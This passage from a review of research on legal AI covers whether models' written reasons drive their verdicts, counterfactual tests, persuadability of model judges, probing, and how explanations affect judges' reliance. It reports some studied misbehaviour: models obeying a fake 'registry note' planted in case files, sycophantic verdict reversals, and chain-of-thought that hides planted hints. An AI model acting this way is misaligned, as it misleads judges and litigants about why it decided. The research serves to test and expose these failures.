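The advocates clearly preferred GPT-4o mini, but METEOR and most of the other automatic scores favoured Qwen, which the advocates rated lowest for linking. An explanation can evidently share many words with a good one and still be poor. A court that chose its software by automatic scores could end up with the model whose reasons lawyers find least convincing.

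A skilful argument for the wrong result can score highly on Linking, which measures how well the text supports the *predicted* outcome. Mistral was the worst of the four models at predicting outcomes, yet the advocates rated its explanations second best. The models were also given the deciding court's own ruling, so the advocates were rating accounts of reasoning that a court had already supplied.

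Kang and colleagues ran a much larger study for JPO. In 800 cases, three legal experts who did not know which model had written the four parts judged each part satisfactory or unsatisfactory. They approved 88 per cent of the parts on facts, 81 per cent on articles, 77 per cent on charges and 70 per cent on sentences. Before reinforcement learning, the figures were 71, 66, 59 and 47 per cent. Agreement among the experts was 0.73, higher than in either of the Indian studies.

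The experts' ratings also correlated with the automatic consistency scores, with rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match. Kang and colleagues conclude that the scores track the quality of the reasoning, but the scores are computed from only the facts and the final answer. The correlation therefore shows only that experts tended to approve reasoning that came with a plausible answer. Good reasoning may have produced those answers, or the experts may have judged the reasoning to be sound because the answer was plausible.

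### Telling cases apart

Answers to tasks with a single right answer can be graded without relying on taste. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can distinguish precedents, the skill a lawyer needs to spot an unanswered counterargument. They generated pairs of trade-secret cases, each with four of CATO's factors, and used a conventional program to work out the right answers. The models also received a chart showing strong and weak links between the factors and broader legal concerns.

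A difference between two cases is significant if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot play it down. In the earlier dispute about bribery and deception, the absence of deception was not significant, because the plaintiff could point to the bribery instead. The absence of deception would have been significant if the defendant had used no questionable means. The links between factors and concerns complicate this analysis, because a factor weakly linked to a concern stops counting if the other side has a factor strongly linked to the same concern.

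Five models that write long chains of thought attempted 253 problems at each level of difficulty.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| List all the differences that could weaken the precedent | 100% |
| Determine whether one side can emphasise a given difference and whether the other can play it down | 65–92% |
| Find all the significant differences | 11–34% |

The marking of the hardest task was strict, since a single wrong or missing difference made the whole answer wrong. Still, an accumulation of small errors does not fully explain the drop. GPT-5 was right about 92 per cent of the individual differences in the middle task. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight differences, so with the same accuracy and independent errors, it would have got everything right at least half the time:

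$$0.92^8 \approx 0.51$$

No model scored above 34 per cent on the hardest task, which combined the steps. Zhang and colleagues generated separate problems for each task, so the problems in this one may have been harder, but combining the steps also seems to have been difficult in itself.

The reasoning gave little sign of this. In one example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b correctly listed four differences, then classified one as significant on the ground that the precedent had no other factor supporting the same legal issue. The precedent did have another, which the chart connected to the issue by a different route. The passage reads like a completed check, and only someone who went back to the chart would notice the omission. Longer reasoning was not a sign of care either. In the middle task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens of reasoning for its wrong answers and 3,081 for its right ones.

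Writing out the reasoning seemed to help. A version of Qwen3 trained to reason at length correctly answered 79 per cent of the problems of middle difficulty and 34 per cent of the hardest, while a version without this training answered 30 per cent of the middle problems and none of the hardest. The two versions differ in more than the text they write, so the written steps may not be what produced the better answers.

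All these models date from 2025, so the scores probably understate what the best current models can do. But the test gave the models a tidy list of factors and a chart of how they relate, and a court file contains neither.

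## Tests of whether the decision depends on the stated reasons

A language model can write legally correct reasons that had no influence on its decision, and careful reading will not reveal this. Researchers test for influence by changing a stated reason, holding everything else fixed and seeing whether the decision changes.

Suppose the draft in the landlord's case relies on a photograph from the day the tenant moved in, which shows an undamaged floor. A tester replaces it with one showing the floor already scratched and changes nothing else in the file. If the program still lets the landlord keep the €900, its verdict did not depend on the photograph.

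A single swap can mislead, though. The verdict may stay the same because another reason was enough to support it, such as an email in which the tenant admits the damage, so the tester has to remove the email as well. The verdict may also change for no legal reason, because language models sometimes answer differently when a question is reworded. To measure this, the tester also makes edits that should not matter, such as changing the file number. A sound program changes its verdict when the photograph changes, but not when only the file number does.

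Lawyers' ratings cannot replace a test of whether the decision depends on the stated reasons. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026), a paper about explaining human choices, points out that when a predictor is followed by a "narrator" that puts the predicted choice into words, the reasons given can be convincing but have nothing to do with what led to the choice.

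### Cases built to isolate one condition

The experiment is easiest to interpret when the researchers know the correct rule. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, therefore trained neural networks on artificial cases that they had generated from explicit legal rules. One set of rules comes from an experiment by Bench-Capon in 1993 and covers an invented benefit for people who visit a spouse in hospital. An applicant must meet six conditions:

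- be of pensionable age (60 for women, 65 for men)
- have paid at least four of the last five contributions
- be the patient's spouse
- not be absent from the UK
- have no more than £3,000 in capital
- live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the spouse is an out-patient

Bench-Capon's networks classified more than 98 per cent of the test cases correctly, but they had not properly learned the conditions on age and distance. This barely lowered their accuracy because the ineligible applicants in the test cases failed about four of the six conditions on average. A program that checked only four conditions would still have classified 98.95 per cent of the cases correctly.

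Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment with modern networks and up to 50,000 training cases, compared with 2,400 in the original. They also built test sets that each isolate one condition. In the set for age, every applicant meets the other five conditions, so eligibility depends only on age and gender. A program that ignores both would classify everyone as eligible and be right about only 42.5 per cent of these cases.

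They did the same with real law, the rules in the Dutch Civil Code on when someone must repair the damage they caused. The team reduced these rules to ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 possible cases, 112 of them with a duty to repair. Suppose a program applies the rules perfectly except that it ignores whether the act was unlawful. It would be wrong about 56 of the 1,024 cases, which gives it an accuracy of

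$$1 - \frac{56}{1024} \approx 0.945$$

All 56 mistakes fall among the 168 cases that isolate unlawfulness, where its accuracy would be

$$1 - \frac{56}{168} \approx 0.667$$

A vendor could truthfully advertise 94.5 per cent accuracy for a program that makes people pay for lawful acts.

Steging and colleagues conclude that such test sets show which parts of a rule a network has learned, and that training data designed to address the gaps can improve its learning. Bench-Capon had also adjusted his training data this way, and his networks then learned the missing conditions better, though still not fully. Their overall accuracy stayed about the same, so accuracy alone would have revealed neither the problem nor the improvement.

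Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, apply the idea to written descriptions of Chinese criminal cases. They built 11,478 pairs of cases covering 261 charges. In one case of each pair, the facts establish the charge. The other case changes one decisive condition, such as an element of the offence or the defendant's culpability, so that the charge fails, but otherwise keeps the facts as similar as possible. The team calls a model's tendency to find the charge established in both cases "guilty bias".

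To measure this bias, Wang and colleagues check whether a correction changes the wrong verdict and preserves the right one in the matching case. If they counted only wrongful guilty verdicts, a model that became more lenient in every case would score better, even though it would also acquit people whose guilt the facts establish. In a second set of tests, the researchers shorten some case descriptions without removing decisive evidence, so a model cannot do well by treating every short description as insufficient.

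The team also tried to correct the errors inside Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They took pairs of cases that the model had judged correctly, compared its internal states for the two cases in each pair, and used the difference to adjust its state in cases it had wrongly judged guilty. This could reverse between 71 and 83 per cent of the wrong verdicts, depending on the type of condition, but it also weakened the correct guilty verdict in the matching case. This side effect, which the team's own editing method limits, suggests that the model does not neatly separate the decisive fact from a general tendency towards guilty verdicts.

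All these tests involve editing the facts, so a program that writes no reasons could pass them and the similar test of JPO. A tester has to change the law to find out whether the law named in a model's reasons affects the verdict.

### Swapping the law and keeping the facts

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, ran this test on seven open-weight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. They instructed each model to reason step by step, name the authority it relied on and give a verdict. Then they reran the same facts with an unrelated authority. In their illustration, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. A typical model finds a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention, on private and family life, but no violation of Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment.

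The models named the right authority in 66.7 to 100 per cent of their outputs. This was easy, since the instructions required them to name an authority and most restated the one in the question in their opening sentence. Their verdicts changed much less reliably. The table shows the range across models. Each comparison of all cases includes about thirty cases per model.

| Source of the cases | What changed | Verdict changed, all cases | Verdict changed, cases where the right answer changes |
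|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Article 8 became Article 3 | 31–59% | 21–53% |
| US Supreme Court | "Criminal procedure" became "economic activity" | 30–77% | 33–67% |
| Confidentiality agreements | One contractual obligation became another | 43–50% | 50–67% |
| US precedents (CaseHOLD) | The precedent's name became "Doe v. Roe" | 0–22% | – |

The figures for all cases are easy to misread because the right answer does not change in every case. If the state violated neither article, "no violation" is correct both times, and a model that applied each article correctly would not change its verdict. In the confidentiality agreements, the right answer changes in only 12 of the 30 cases, so a perfect model would change its verdict in 40 per cent of them. The tested models did so slightly more often.

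For three of the six models tested on these agreements, the published percentages are enough to calculate how many of the verdict changes were correct. The verdict changed in 8 of the 12 cases where it should have changed, and in 5 of the 18 where it should have stayed the same. The named obligation evidently had some influence on these models, but they made both kinds of error.

Only cases where swapping the authority changes the right answer test dependence cleanly, because a model that gives the same verdict both times must be wrong at least once. A perfect model would change its verdict in all of these cases, and a model that ignored the authority would change it in none. But a model that chose between two verdicts at random would change its verdict half the time, so the results also need a baseline for random variation. Sadhu and colleagues reworded the question in the Strasbourg cases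 without changing the article or the facts, and 14 to 23 per cent of the verdicts changed. For most models, swapping the article had a clearly larger effect than rewording the question. For Llama-3-8B, swapping the article changed 21 per cent of verdicts, and rewording the question changed 15 per cent.

A model may also fail this test because it applies the named article badly, not because it ignores it. Qwen3-8B was right about 89 per cent of the Article 8 questions it answered. If it were equally good at Article 3 and its errors were independent, its verdict would change whenever it got both questions right or both wrong:

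$$0.89^2 + 0.11^2 \approx 0.80$$

The observed figure was 48 per cent. Poor legal judgment therefore does not seem to explain the whole gap, although the cases in this subset may be harder.

The low figures for CaseHOLD are much weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning. In this task, a model reads an excerpt from an American judgment and picks, from five options, the missing statement of what a cited precedent decided. The researchers replaced only the precedent's name. A lawyer could probably still pick the right option from the surrounding text, and Sadhu and colleagues accept that the name may be redundant. The Supreme Court task has a different weakness. It asks which area of law a case belongs to, and its "authority" is a subject heading that no judge would cite as a reason.

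Neither a larger model nor legal training solved the problem. The 70-billion-parameter model changed its verdict in 40 per cent of all the Strasbourg cases, well within the range of the smaller models. A model trained with LegalΔ's reward for information gain did so in 33 per cent, but the researchers had to reconstruct it on a different base model, so the original might behave differently.

Sadhu and colleagues also tried to find out when each model's verdict settled. At the end of every sentence, they used the model's internal state to estimate the answer it was heading towards. The verdict never settled before the model first named the authority. However, the models usually named it in their opening sentence, before the first measurement. The researchers acknowledge that their method would produce this result whether or not the authority came first in the reasoning.

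Another experiment added a fake "registry note" to the facts of the Strasbourg cases, instructing the model to find a violation. Five models did so in 73 to 96 per cent of cases. Many of these verdicts would have been the same without the note, which changed the verdict in 18 to 41 per cent of cases. Even this lower range should worry a court, because the parties write much of the case file.

With about thirty cases per comparison, the percentages are rough. The confidence interval for Qwen3-8B's 33 per cent on all the Strasbourg cases runs from 15 to 52 per cent, and most of the differences between models could be due to chance. The subset of confidentiality agreements has at most 12 cases per model. The study comes from a company, Lexsi Labs, and a court considering one of these models would be wise to repeat the test independently on a larger set of its own cases.

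### When a verdict should follow the argument

A judge has to be open to persuasion by both sides, so a verdict that changes with the parties' arguments is not necessarily a bad sign. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much the quality of the advocate affects a model's decision. They published their first results in April 2026 and have since extended them.

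The study used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each appeal, so either outcome was defensible. Four language models, acting as advocates, wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, then read the facts and one argument from each side. The two arguments always came from different advocates.

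Each advocate was equally likely to argue for either party. If the arguments made no difference, every advocate would therefore win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from this for two advocates who meet in *n* trials and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of them:

$$p = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, *p* is 50/200 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points above an even split. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, *p* ranged from 8 to 20 points, depending on the judge set-up. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and 91 per cent of the time.

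A low score can mean that the model assesses the case independently, or that it cannot tell good arguments from bad ones and decides more or less at random. Two further tests help separate these explanations. In one, the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they first had the model decide without any arguments, then gave it a single argument for the side it had decided against. The table compares five of the set-ups.

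| Judge model | Average advocate effect (points) | Verdict reversed when the order changed | Verdict reversed by a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 11 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 10 | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 11 | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 19 | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 9 | 58% | 82% |

For the last two columns, the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro because Google had withdrawn the earlier version. GPT-5-nano had the smallest advocate effect in the table, but changing the order of the arguments reversed most of its verdicts, and a single argument was usually enough to sway it. The three large commercial models gave much more stable answers, but an order effect of 11 to 18 per cent is still hard to defend in court, because some parties would win or lose according to whose argument the program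 read first.

A program's verdict should never depend on the order in which the arguments are presented. It can properly change when an advocate raises a point of law that the judge had missed, since hearings exist for that purpose. The harder case is an advocate who makes the same point as an earlier lawyer, but in better prose. If the better prose changes the verdict, the program favours parties who can afford skilled advocates.

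Suttle and Lillis tested how much the legal content mattered by having each of two advocate models argue against a copy of itself, with one copy given a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, but usually by a small margin. Only one comparison, in which it won 68 per cent of the trials, was statistically significant on its own. Legal content therefore seems to have some influence, but the experiment cannot show how much of the advocate effect is due to style.

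Two law graduates also compared pairs of arguments for the same side. Both preferred GPT-5.1, the advocate that did best with the model judges. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, although it consistently persuaded the model judges least. The model judges may be responding to something that lawyers do not value, but the graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, barely more than chance. Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges, who may also be swayed by a skilled advocate, so the results do not show whether model judges are more easily swayed.

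Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11 per cent of trials when it was given only the opposing argument, and in 55 per cent when the conversation also included its own earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. If a judge objects to a chatbot's first answer and it changes its verdict, she may mistake sycophancy for a second opinion.

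### Legal factors inside a model

Researchers can look inside the model for the legal concepts that appear in its reasons, instead of editing the input. Zhang and Ashley did this for the 26 factors that CATO uses to describe trade-secret disputes. They gave three small open models short passages, each written to express one factor or none. One passage describes a company that kept its specifications on a shared drive without access controls, which expresses the factor that the plaintiff took no security measures.

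Zhang and Ashley trained probes to detect whether a passage contains a given factor. A probe is a simple classifier that makes this prediction from a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it processes the passage. On new passages, the best probes distinguished passages with a factor from those without it almost perfectly for all 26 factors in all three models, scoring between 0.998 and 1, where 0.5 is chance.

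A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs also came close to a perfect score. Several passages about security measures contain the same phrase about a shared drive with "no access controls", so recognising the phrase is enough to classify them. The probes may therefore be detecting familiar wording rather than a legal concept. Zhang and Ashley suggest a better test, using passages with nearly the same words but different legal facts, such as one in which someone other than the plaintiff takes the security measures.

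They also broke the activations down into tens of thousands of "features", each responding to a recurring pattern in the text, and looked for the single feature that best predicted each factor. In the smallest model, the same feature best predicted both that someone could reverse-engineer the product and that the defendant had actually done so. A lawyer would distinguish these factors, because the first favours the defendant even if nobody took the product apart, while the second shows how the defendant obtained the information.

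Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. A clerk may remember that the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement and still decide the case because the defendant's lawyer is well known. To show that a factor affects the verdict, researchers would have to suppress or strengthen the model's internal feature for that factor and see whether the verdict changes. Zhang and Ashley leave this experiment to future work. Wang and colleagues changed verdicts in their criminal cases by changing internal states, which is stronger evidence of influence, although they worked with whole cases rather than named legal factors.

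### What the written reasoning leaves out

Research on chain of thought outside law has found the same gap between reasons and answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, review this work and set out four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. The landlord's draft can illustrate them:

- **Relevance:** if someone reverses the step about the photograph, the answer should change.
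- **Dependence:** the answer should result from the written steps, not from something else in the file.
- **Completeness:** the draft should mention everything that had an important influence on the answer.
- **Soundness:** the steps should follow the standards of good reasoning, including legal ones.

Some studies test completeness by adding a hint, such as "the answer is C", to a multiple-choice question. When the model switches to C, researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. In the remaining cases, the written reasoning gave only other arguments for C.

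A court file may contain hints about the outcome, such as a clerk's note on the cover sheet that says "likely to be dismissed" or a party's quotation from a press report that predicts the result. If the model follows the clerk's note but writes only about the merits, the judge who checks its reasoning will find no mention of the note. A simple test would be to remove the cover sheet and run the case again to see whether the decision changes.

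Written reasoning can also contain errors that the answer does not reflect. A model may miscalculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct length of 13 in the next line without comment. Suttle and Lillis noticed a related problem in their 24,000 trials, where the winner a model named on the last line occasionally appeared to contradict the reasoning above it. A judge reading a single draft would probably notice the contradiction, but a court that extracted only the last line for its statistics would not.

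Barez and colleagues still recommend written reasoning for communication and for monitoring models, and they accept that it can be faithful without describing every internal calculation. They also cite a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that tests with planted hints can exaggerate unfaithfulness. But Barez and colleagues object to treating the text as an explanation without further checks, which they estimate 22 per cent of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought did. In law and finance, 3 of 13 papers did so, a sample too small to show whether legal researchers are more careful.

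None of these experiments used the most capable models of autumn 2026. The persuadability study came closest, with large commercial models from late 2025. Sadhu and colleagues tested only open-weight models, Wang and colleagues used models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, and Zhang and Ashley's largest had 8 billion. The figures for planted hints come from models released in early 2025. Newer models may do better, but the results for the 70-billion-parameter model are a reason not to assume that size alone is enough.

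A court could run some of these tests itself. To swap the article or the cover sheet, or to change the order of the arguments, it only needs to submit files and read the verdicts, so these tests work even on a commercial model whose weights are secret. Probing for legal factors requires access to the model's activations, which a vendor would have to provide.

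## How explanations change what judges and litigants do

Swapping the article or the photograph tests only the software. In court, a judge reads the output and can reject it, so an unfaithful explanation does the most harm when it stops her from noticing a mistake. Experiments can measure this effect by giving some people an output with an explanation and others the same output without one.

### Measuring overreliance

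*From Text to Trust* (2025), an experiment on AI-assisted decisions, measures overreliance as the share of a model's wrong answers that participants adopted, and underreliance as the share of its right answers that they rejected. Researchers have to count the two separately, because an explanation that makes people trust every output more will reduce underreliance but increase overreliance.

Suppose the VAT predictor gets 80 of 100 claims right. One group of judges sees only the prediction, and another also sees a highlighted sentence.

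| | Prediction alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 80) | 60 (75%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong predictions accepted (of 20) | 8 (40%) | 14 (70%) |
| Wrong predictions caught (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 82 |

The explanation halves the number of errors caught, yet the judges decide more cases correctly, because they stop rejecting so many good predictions. Whether they gain overall depends on the predictor. If it is right with probability *a*, the explanation changes the share of correct decisions by

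$$0.20a - 0.30(1-a)$$

which is positive only when *a* is above 0.6. On unusual claims, where the predictor might be right half the time, the same highlights would cost the judges five percentage points. A vendor who reported only the rise from 72 to 82 would be telling the truth.

### Highlights, warnings and the first results

*Scalable and explainable legal prediction* (Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2021) reports the SCALE team's early test on disputes over internet domain names, in which a trademark owner must prove, among other things, that the holder registered and used the name in bad faith. A neural network predicted the decisions and highlighted the text with the largest attention weights. The highlights did not demonstrably make the 61 participants faster or more accurate. A study of that size could miss a small benefit, and attention weights are a doubtful guide to which text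 a classifier used.

A more serious worry is that explanations can increase overreliance on wrong recommendations. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which this happened, including a 2021 experiment by Bansal and co-authors whose tasks included questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test.

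A court might try to counter this with a warning. Wisconsin's courts may use risk scores only with a list of cautions, and Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested those cautions on 878 Americans with jury experience. The participants considered fifty past defendants whose records showed whether they had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed the participants' risk estimates and confidence but not their bail decisions, and did not help them identify who had reoffended. Plainer wording made no difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate the scores were.

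Engel and Grgić-Hlača eventually got participants to follow the advice less by combining feedback, payment for accuracy and strong graphical warnings. But they then discounted the advice more when it was closer to the truth. People who generally distrust the advice are no better at telling good outputs from bad ones than people who generally trust it.

### Reasons written by newer models

Those studies used models that are now old, and explanations from current language models read differently. Even so, the written analyses tested in *From Text to Trust* did not significantly change accuracy, overreliance or underreliance when people predicted whether defendants would reoffend.

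Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, got a much better result on LSAT questions. They gave 80 science and engineering students ten questions each with ChatGPT-5's answers, choosing the questions so that six of the answers were right. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's explanation, a human expert's explanation from Bansal's study, or the model's probability for each option.

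| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the model's explanations led students to more often agree with its right answers and correct its wrong ones, the opposite of the pattern in the VAT example. Students who saw only the answers scored below the 60 per cent they would have got by accepting every one. But even the best group failed to correct more than half of the model's mistakes.

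The gain in overall accuracy is better supported than the finding on error correction. The paper compares individual groups only on accuracy, and it reports identical test statistics for both measures, probably because of a copying mistake. Each group had only 20 students.

With visual puzzles, the same team found no such benefit. In one study, 27 students answered, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while their accuracy went from 49.8 to 48.8 per cent. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit LSAT questions because both are verbal. An LSAT question also contains everything a reader needs to check each step of the explanation, whereas someone working from a court file has to find the evidence first.

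### Explanations that lead back to the file

Worledge and colleagues built their software for that problem. In Los Angeles, companies that buy unpaid debts sue the debtors, and only 6 per cent of defendants in debt collection cases respond. When a defendant doesn't respond, the court can grant a default judgment, a ruling made without hearing the other side. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per file to check more than a dozen requirements, such as whether the company proved that it owns the debt. With no opponent to point out a defect, the attorney reviewing the file is usually the only person who might catch it.

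For each requirement, the Default Assistant retrieves relevant pages, and a language model, GPT-4.1, picks out quotations and tables. A conventional program then searches the original documents for each of these and discards any it cannot find. The model then writes a recommendation and a short explanation, with links to the passages that were found. The reviewer can follow a link to the page where the company states the date of the last payment and see that the date is wrong, without knowing how the model reached its recommendation.

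In a test of the assistant, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed real case files with or without it. Those with the assistant were 26 per cent faster and, on average across the requirements, 5.3 percentage points more accurate. They made 62 per cent fewer errors on the question of the debt's balance when the original lender wrote it off.

The rejection of defective files matters more for the question of overreliance. In 18 files, the company had asked for more in its request for judgment than in its complaint. Judging by their detection rates, the students caught 11 of these without help and 17 with it. (The paper describes this as a difference of one or two cases, but by its own figures the difference is six.) The gain was much smaller for the most serious defects, such as an expired claim, where the number caught rose from 8 of 11 to 9. For files missing proof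 of the debtor's address, the number caught fell slightly, from 13 of 19 to 12.

The assistant was wrong on 2 to 7 per cent of files for some requirements and up to 13 per cent for others. The students caught most of these mistakes, but across the requirements they also accepted some that unaided students had avoided. Worledge and colleagues conclude that the gains from following good advice outweighed these losses.

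Nobody in the experiment received recommendations without explanations and links, so the results do not isolate the effect of those additions. The students may have improved mainly because the recommendations were good. The students beat the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three points, and the difference was not statistically significant. They also had a checklist and up to ten minutes per file, more than the court's staff have.

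### Practising judges

In the largest experiment with working judges, *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half the country's total, to three groups. The first group of 1,197 judges received an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in its use. The second group of 180 received the assistant and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 took only the general course.

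JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and draws on about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. A keyword search finds ten passages for each question, and the answer cites them in footnotes that the judge can open. The targeted training covered invented citations and had judges practise checking answers against the sources.

Judges with the targeted training used the assistant four times as much as those who took the general course. Courts with more of these judges also resolved more cases. The estimated gain for a district with the median share of them is 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 per cent. Appeals fell slightly. The quality of written judgments rose slightly, as measured by using a GPT model to compare opinions by the same judge from before and after the experiment. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choice about 71 per cent of the time, and with each other 73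 per cent of the time.

The judges and cases are real, but the reported outcomes do not include how often a judge caught a wrong answer. The appeal rate is a weak substitute because a litigant must notice the error and be able to afford an appeal. The logs of what judges typed are more informative. The targeted training moved judges away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers take a lot of checking, and towards tasks such as improving or summarising a text. A judge can compare a summary with the document in front of her, so this change probably reduced the risk of overreliance whether or not she opened the footnotes.

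*Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) argues that judges and lawyers are particularly inclined to see AI as superior. Courts have longer experience with risk scores, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on American criminal courts and found no sign of judges using the scores as a shortcut. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment followed them 70 per cent of the time. Their error rates in predicting who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without the tool. The assessment calculates its scores from nine factors with rounded weights, so a judge can follow the calculation, as she could not with a neural network.

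But judges who reject advice have not necessarily detected an error. In another study covered by the review, some of the 62 judges overrode a risk algorithm and did better than it would have. Those who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether a person will misbehave before trial.

None of these trials gave judges the same output with and without an explanation. No published experiment, in real or simulated cases, appears to have done this with practising judges and counted how many wrong outputs they caught. Naidoo, in *From Black Box to Open Court*, also describes the effect of interpretability on legal practice as underexplored.

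### What helps a lawyer or a litigant

An advocate has less reason than a judge to fear a one-sided explanation. If the VAT program supplies an argument for the importer that had nothing to do with its score, her lawyer can still use the argument, and the tax authority's lawyer will attack it. So far, the measured benefit for legal work is mostly speed. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) compared AI highlights and AI summaries of legal complaints in an experiment with 206 law students. Highlights cut the students' time by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The evidence for practising lawyers is even thinner. Worledge and colleagues mention a 2025 test in which four intellectual-property lawyers saved substantial time, but the test did not quantify any change in accuracy.

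The form of the explanation may matter more for choosing the right law. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) studied people who report illegal online content and must choose the legal provision it breaches. It compared a conventional explanation of the AI's choice with "evaluative AI", which usually means setting out the evidence for and against several options instead of defending one. When the AI was wrong, people with evaluative assistance picked the right provision 28 percentage points more often. A judge might also benefit from a draft that argues both sides of the landlord's claim, but that would need to be tested separately.

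Litigants without a lawyer know different things from the adjudicators who decide their claims, so Branting (2020) treats the two groups' needs separately. The importer may not know the rule on deductions, but she knows who signed the delivery notes. If an explanation mentions the notes, she can correct any mistakes it makes about them.

A preliminary study for *JudgmentLens* (2026), a tool that helps people read court judgments, had similar findings. Of the 34 people surveyed, 91 per cent were willing to use an AI reader, though several of those interviewed doubted that its explanations would be faithful to the judgment. Participants cared more about how the court had assessed their evidence than about legal terms. One said, "I wanted to know why the judge ruled that my transfer screenshots were insufficient."

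Litigants' satisfaction is a poor measure of whether anyone has checked the software. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants, who considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the review was minimal.

### When people have to write the reasons

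The duty to write reasons may not discipline judges in the way courts expect. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked real judges (31 from the US federal courts, according to Posner and Saran (2025) in *Judge AI*) to decide a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case. The researchers varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the characteristics, so they would fail the completeness test that researchers apply to a chain of thought. When Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, the precedent strongly affected its decisions and the portrayal of the defendant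 did not.

All of Spamann and Klöhn's judges had to give reasons, so the experiment does not show what they would have decided otherwise. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) reports four pre-registered experiments that compared decisions made with and without this duty. They focused on hard cases, in which the formal rule leads to a result that seems unjust. A landlord might, for example, miss a deadline by one day because he was in hospital. Having to write reasons could push a decision-maker towards the rule, because departing from it is harder to defend on paper, but it could also give her room to explain why fairness justifies an exception. Earlier studies had tested whether giving reasons protects judges from cognitive bias, but not whether it changes their willingness to depart from the rule. The experiments also examined whether a precedent from a hard case affects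 the ruling in a later easy one, and vice versa.

According to Katz and Zamir, one reason to expect an effect is that writing makes people deliberate. Software that drafts the reasons could remove that benefit even if every sentence is legally correct, because the judge would only have to approve an argument she had not worked out. Auditors who use AssertIA, the Brazilian audit court's tool, are already in much the same position. In Pakistan, by contrast, the targeted training moved judges from requesting whole texts towards improving existing ones, which leaves them more of the reasoning to do.

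## What courts require of reasons, and of reasons supplied later

A judge who signs reasons that she did not work out herself may still have met her legal obligations, because courts require less of a judgment than many people suppose. The duty to state reasons is a judge's legal obligation to give the grounds for a decision. The European courts have read this duty into two provisions that do not mention reasons: Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair hearing, and Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy and a fair trial.

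### The European minimum

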